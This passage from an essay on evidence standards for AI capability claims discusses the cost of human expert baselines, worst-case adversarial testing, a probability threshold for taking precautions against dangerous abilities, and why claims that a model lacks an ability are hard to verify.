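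Chandra and colleagues write that some models may already have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculations. The model's performance in that comparison is well established, but they only estimated how long experts would take and did not measure how often experts would be right. They could have measured this by giving each problem to three specialists who had not seen it and asking each to spend a day on it. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts, 150 eight-hour days would cost about $143,000.

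Some claims do not need a human baseline. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) gave AI systems one attempt each at ten mathematics research problems with unpublished solutions. About 30 expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the project released the problems, human solutions, AI solutions, reviews and logs. This evidence meets most of the strong standard for claiming that a system can prove such results. It can't show how many mathematicians would have solved the same problems in the same time.

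### How strict to be

The cost of experts is the most obvious reason not to set the standard of evidence too high. An average human attempt in TasteVal cost $9,123, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. At one attempt each, the 24 experts cost about $219,000. Ten experts for every task would have cost about $730,000, which few academic groups could afford. A long human study may also be published after the model it describes is out of date.

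These are good reasons to accept small human baselines, but not poorly described ones. Stating the time limit and the number of participants takes little effort. A good baseline can also be reused for years if the tasks stay secret. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, compared 20 models with the same 24 people.

Testing programs for worst-case weaknesses can also seem unfair, because nobody tests human champions that way. No one can hold Pim Niemeijer's strategy fixed and train an opponent against him for a million games of Stratego, and if someone could, that opponent would probably find a weakness. A team that claims only that its program beats the best humans in ordinary play should not have to prove that the program has no weaknesses, since those humans have not proved that they have none.

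The objection is weaker when people plan to rely on the program. A person who falls for a trick usually learns from it, but the same trick will keep working on a frozen program until someone retrains it. Every copy of the program also has the same flaws, while human experts have different weaknesses and can correct one another. If a hospital replaced 50 doctors with 50 copies of one system, it could not count on one copy to catch another's mistakes.

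The most serious objection to a high standard of evidence is that it can delay warnings. Suppose early tests suggest that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. If its developer waits for a large, preregistered study with many experts, people may misuse the model before the study ends.

How much evidence a developer needs before acting depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the dangerous ability is real, C the cost of taking precautions needlessly and H the harm from failing to take them when the ability is real. Precautions are worthwhile when

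p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H).

If the harm would be 20 times the cost of the precautions, the developer should act once p exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Evidence much too weak to support a claim of superhuman ability can be strong enough to justify precautions. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol was not statistically significant, but a comparable result on a dangerous skill would still be cause for concern.

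A low threshold for acting does not justify overstating the evidence. A developer can restrict a model and say that the evidence is preliminary. If it announces every suspicion as a proven danger, people will stop believing its warnings. It can also begin with precautions that are easy to apply and reverse, then tighten or lift them as it collects better evidence. When a human baseline isn't appropriate or feasible, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers say why and give another point of comparison, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

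### Ability, inability and reliability

One verified success proves that a system can do something. If a model produces a correct proof of a hard theorem without help, it doesn't matter that its previous nine attempts failed. A claim that it does this better than experts requires a fair sample of problems and measurements of expert performance. A claim that it does so reliably requires much more evidence, because one failure in a hundred may be too many.

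Astra's 49 correct answers out of 50 prove that it can do calculations that used to require a specialist. But the 95 per cent interval for its error rate runs up to about 11 per cent, and it applies only to problems like those in the test. This accuracy is excellent for a physicist who checks the results, but it would be alarming in a system that calculated drug doses without supervision.

Safety claims are broader still, because they cover inputs that someone may choose in order to cause a failure. The tester has to search for such inputs, as KataGo's attackers did, and a weak search gives only weak support for a safety claim.

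Claims that a system lacks a dangerous ability are similarly hard to verify, because a failure may be the tester's fault. In TheoPhysEval, Opus 5.5 solved one problem without web access but failed it with web access because it kept reaching its output limit. In TasteVal, an earlier model became more efficient as the researchers let it think for longer, so a tester who tried only the lowest setting would have underestimated it. A company that reports that its model cannot help with a weapon should therefore say who tried to make it help, how long they spent, what tools they gave it, and whether they had drawn out hidden abilities in other models.
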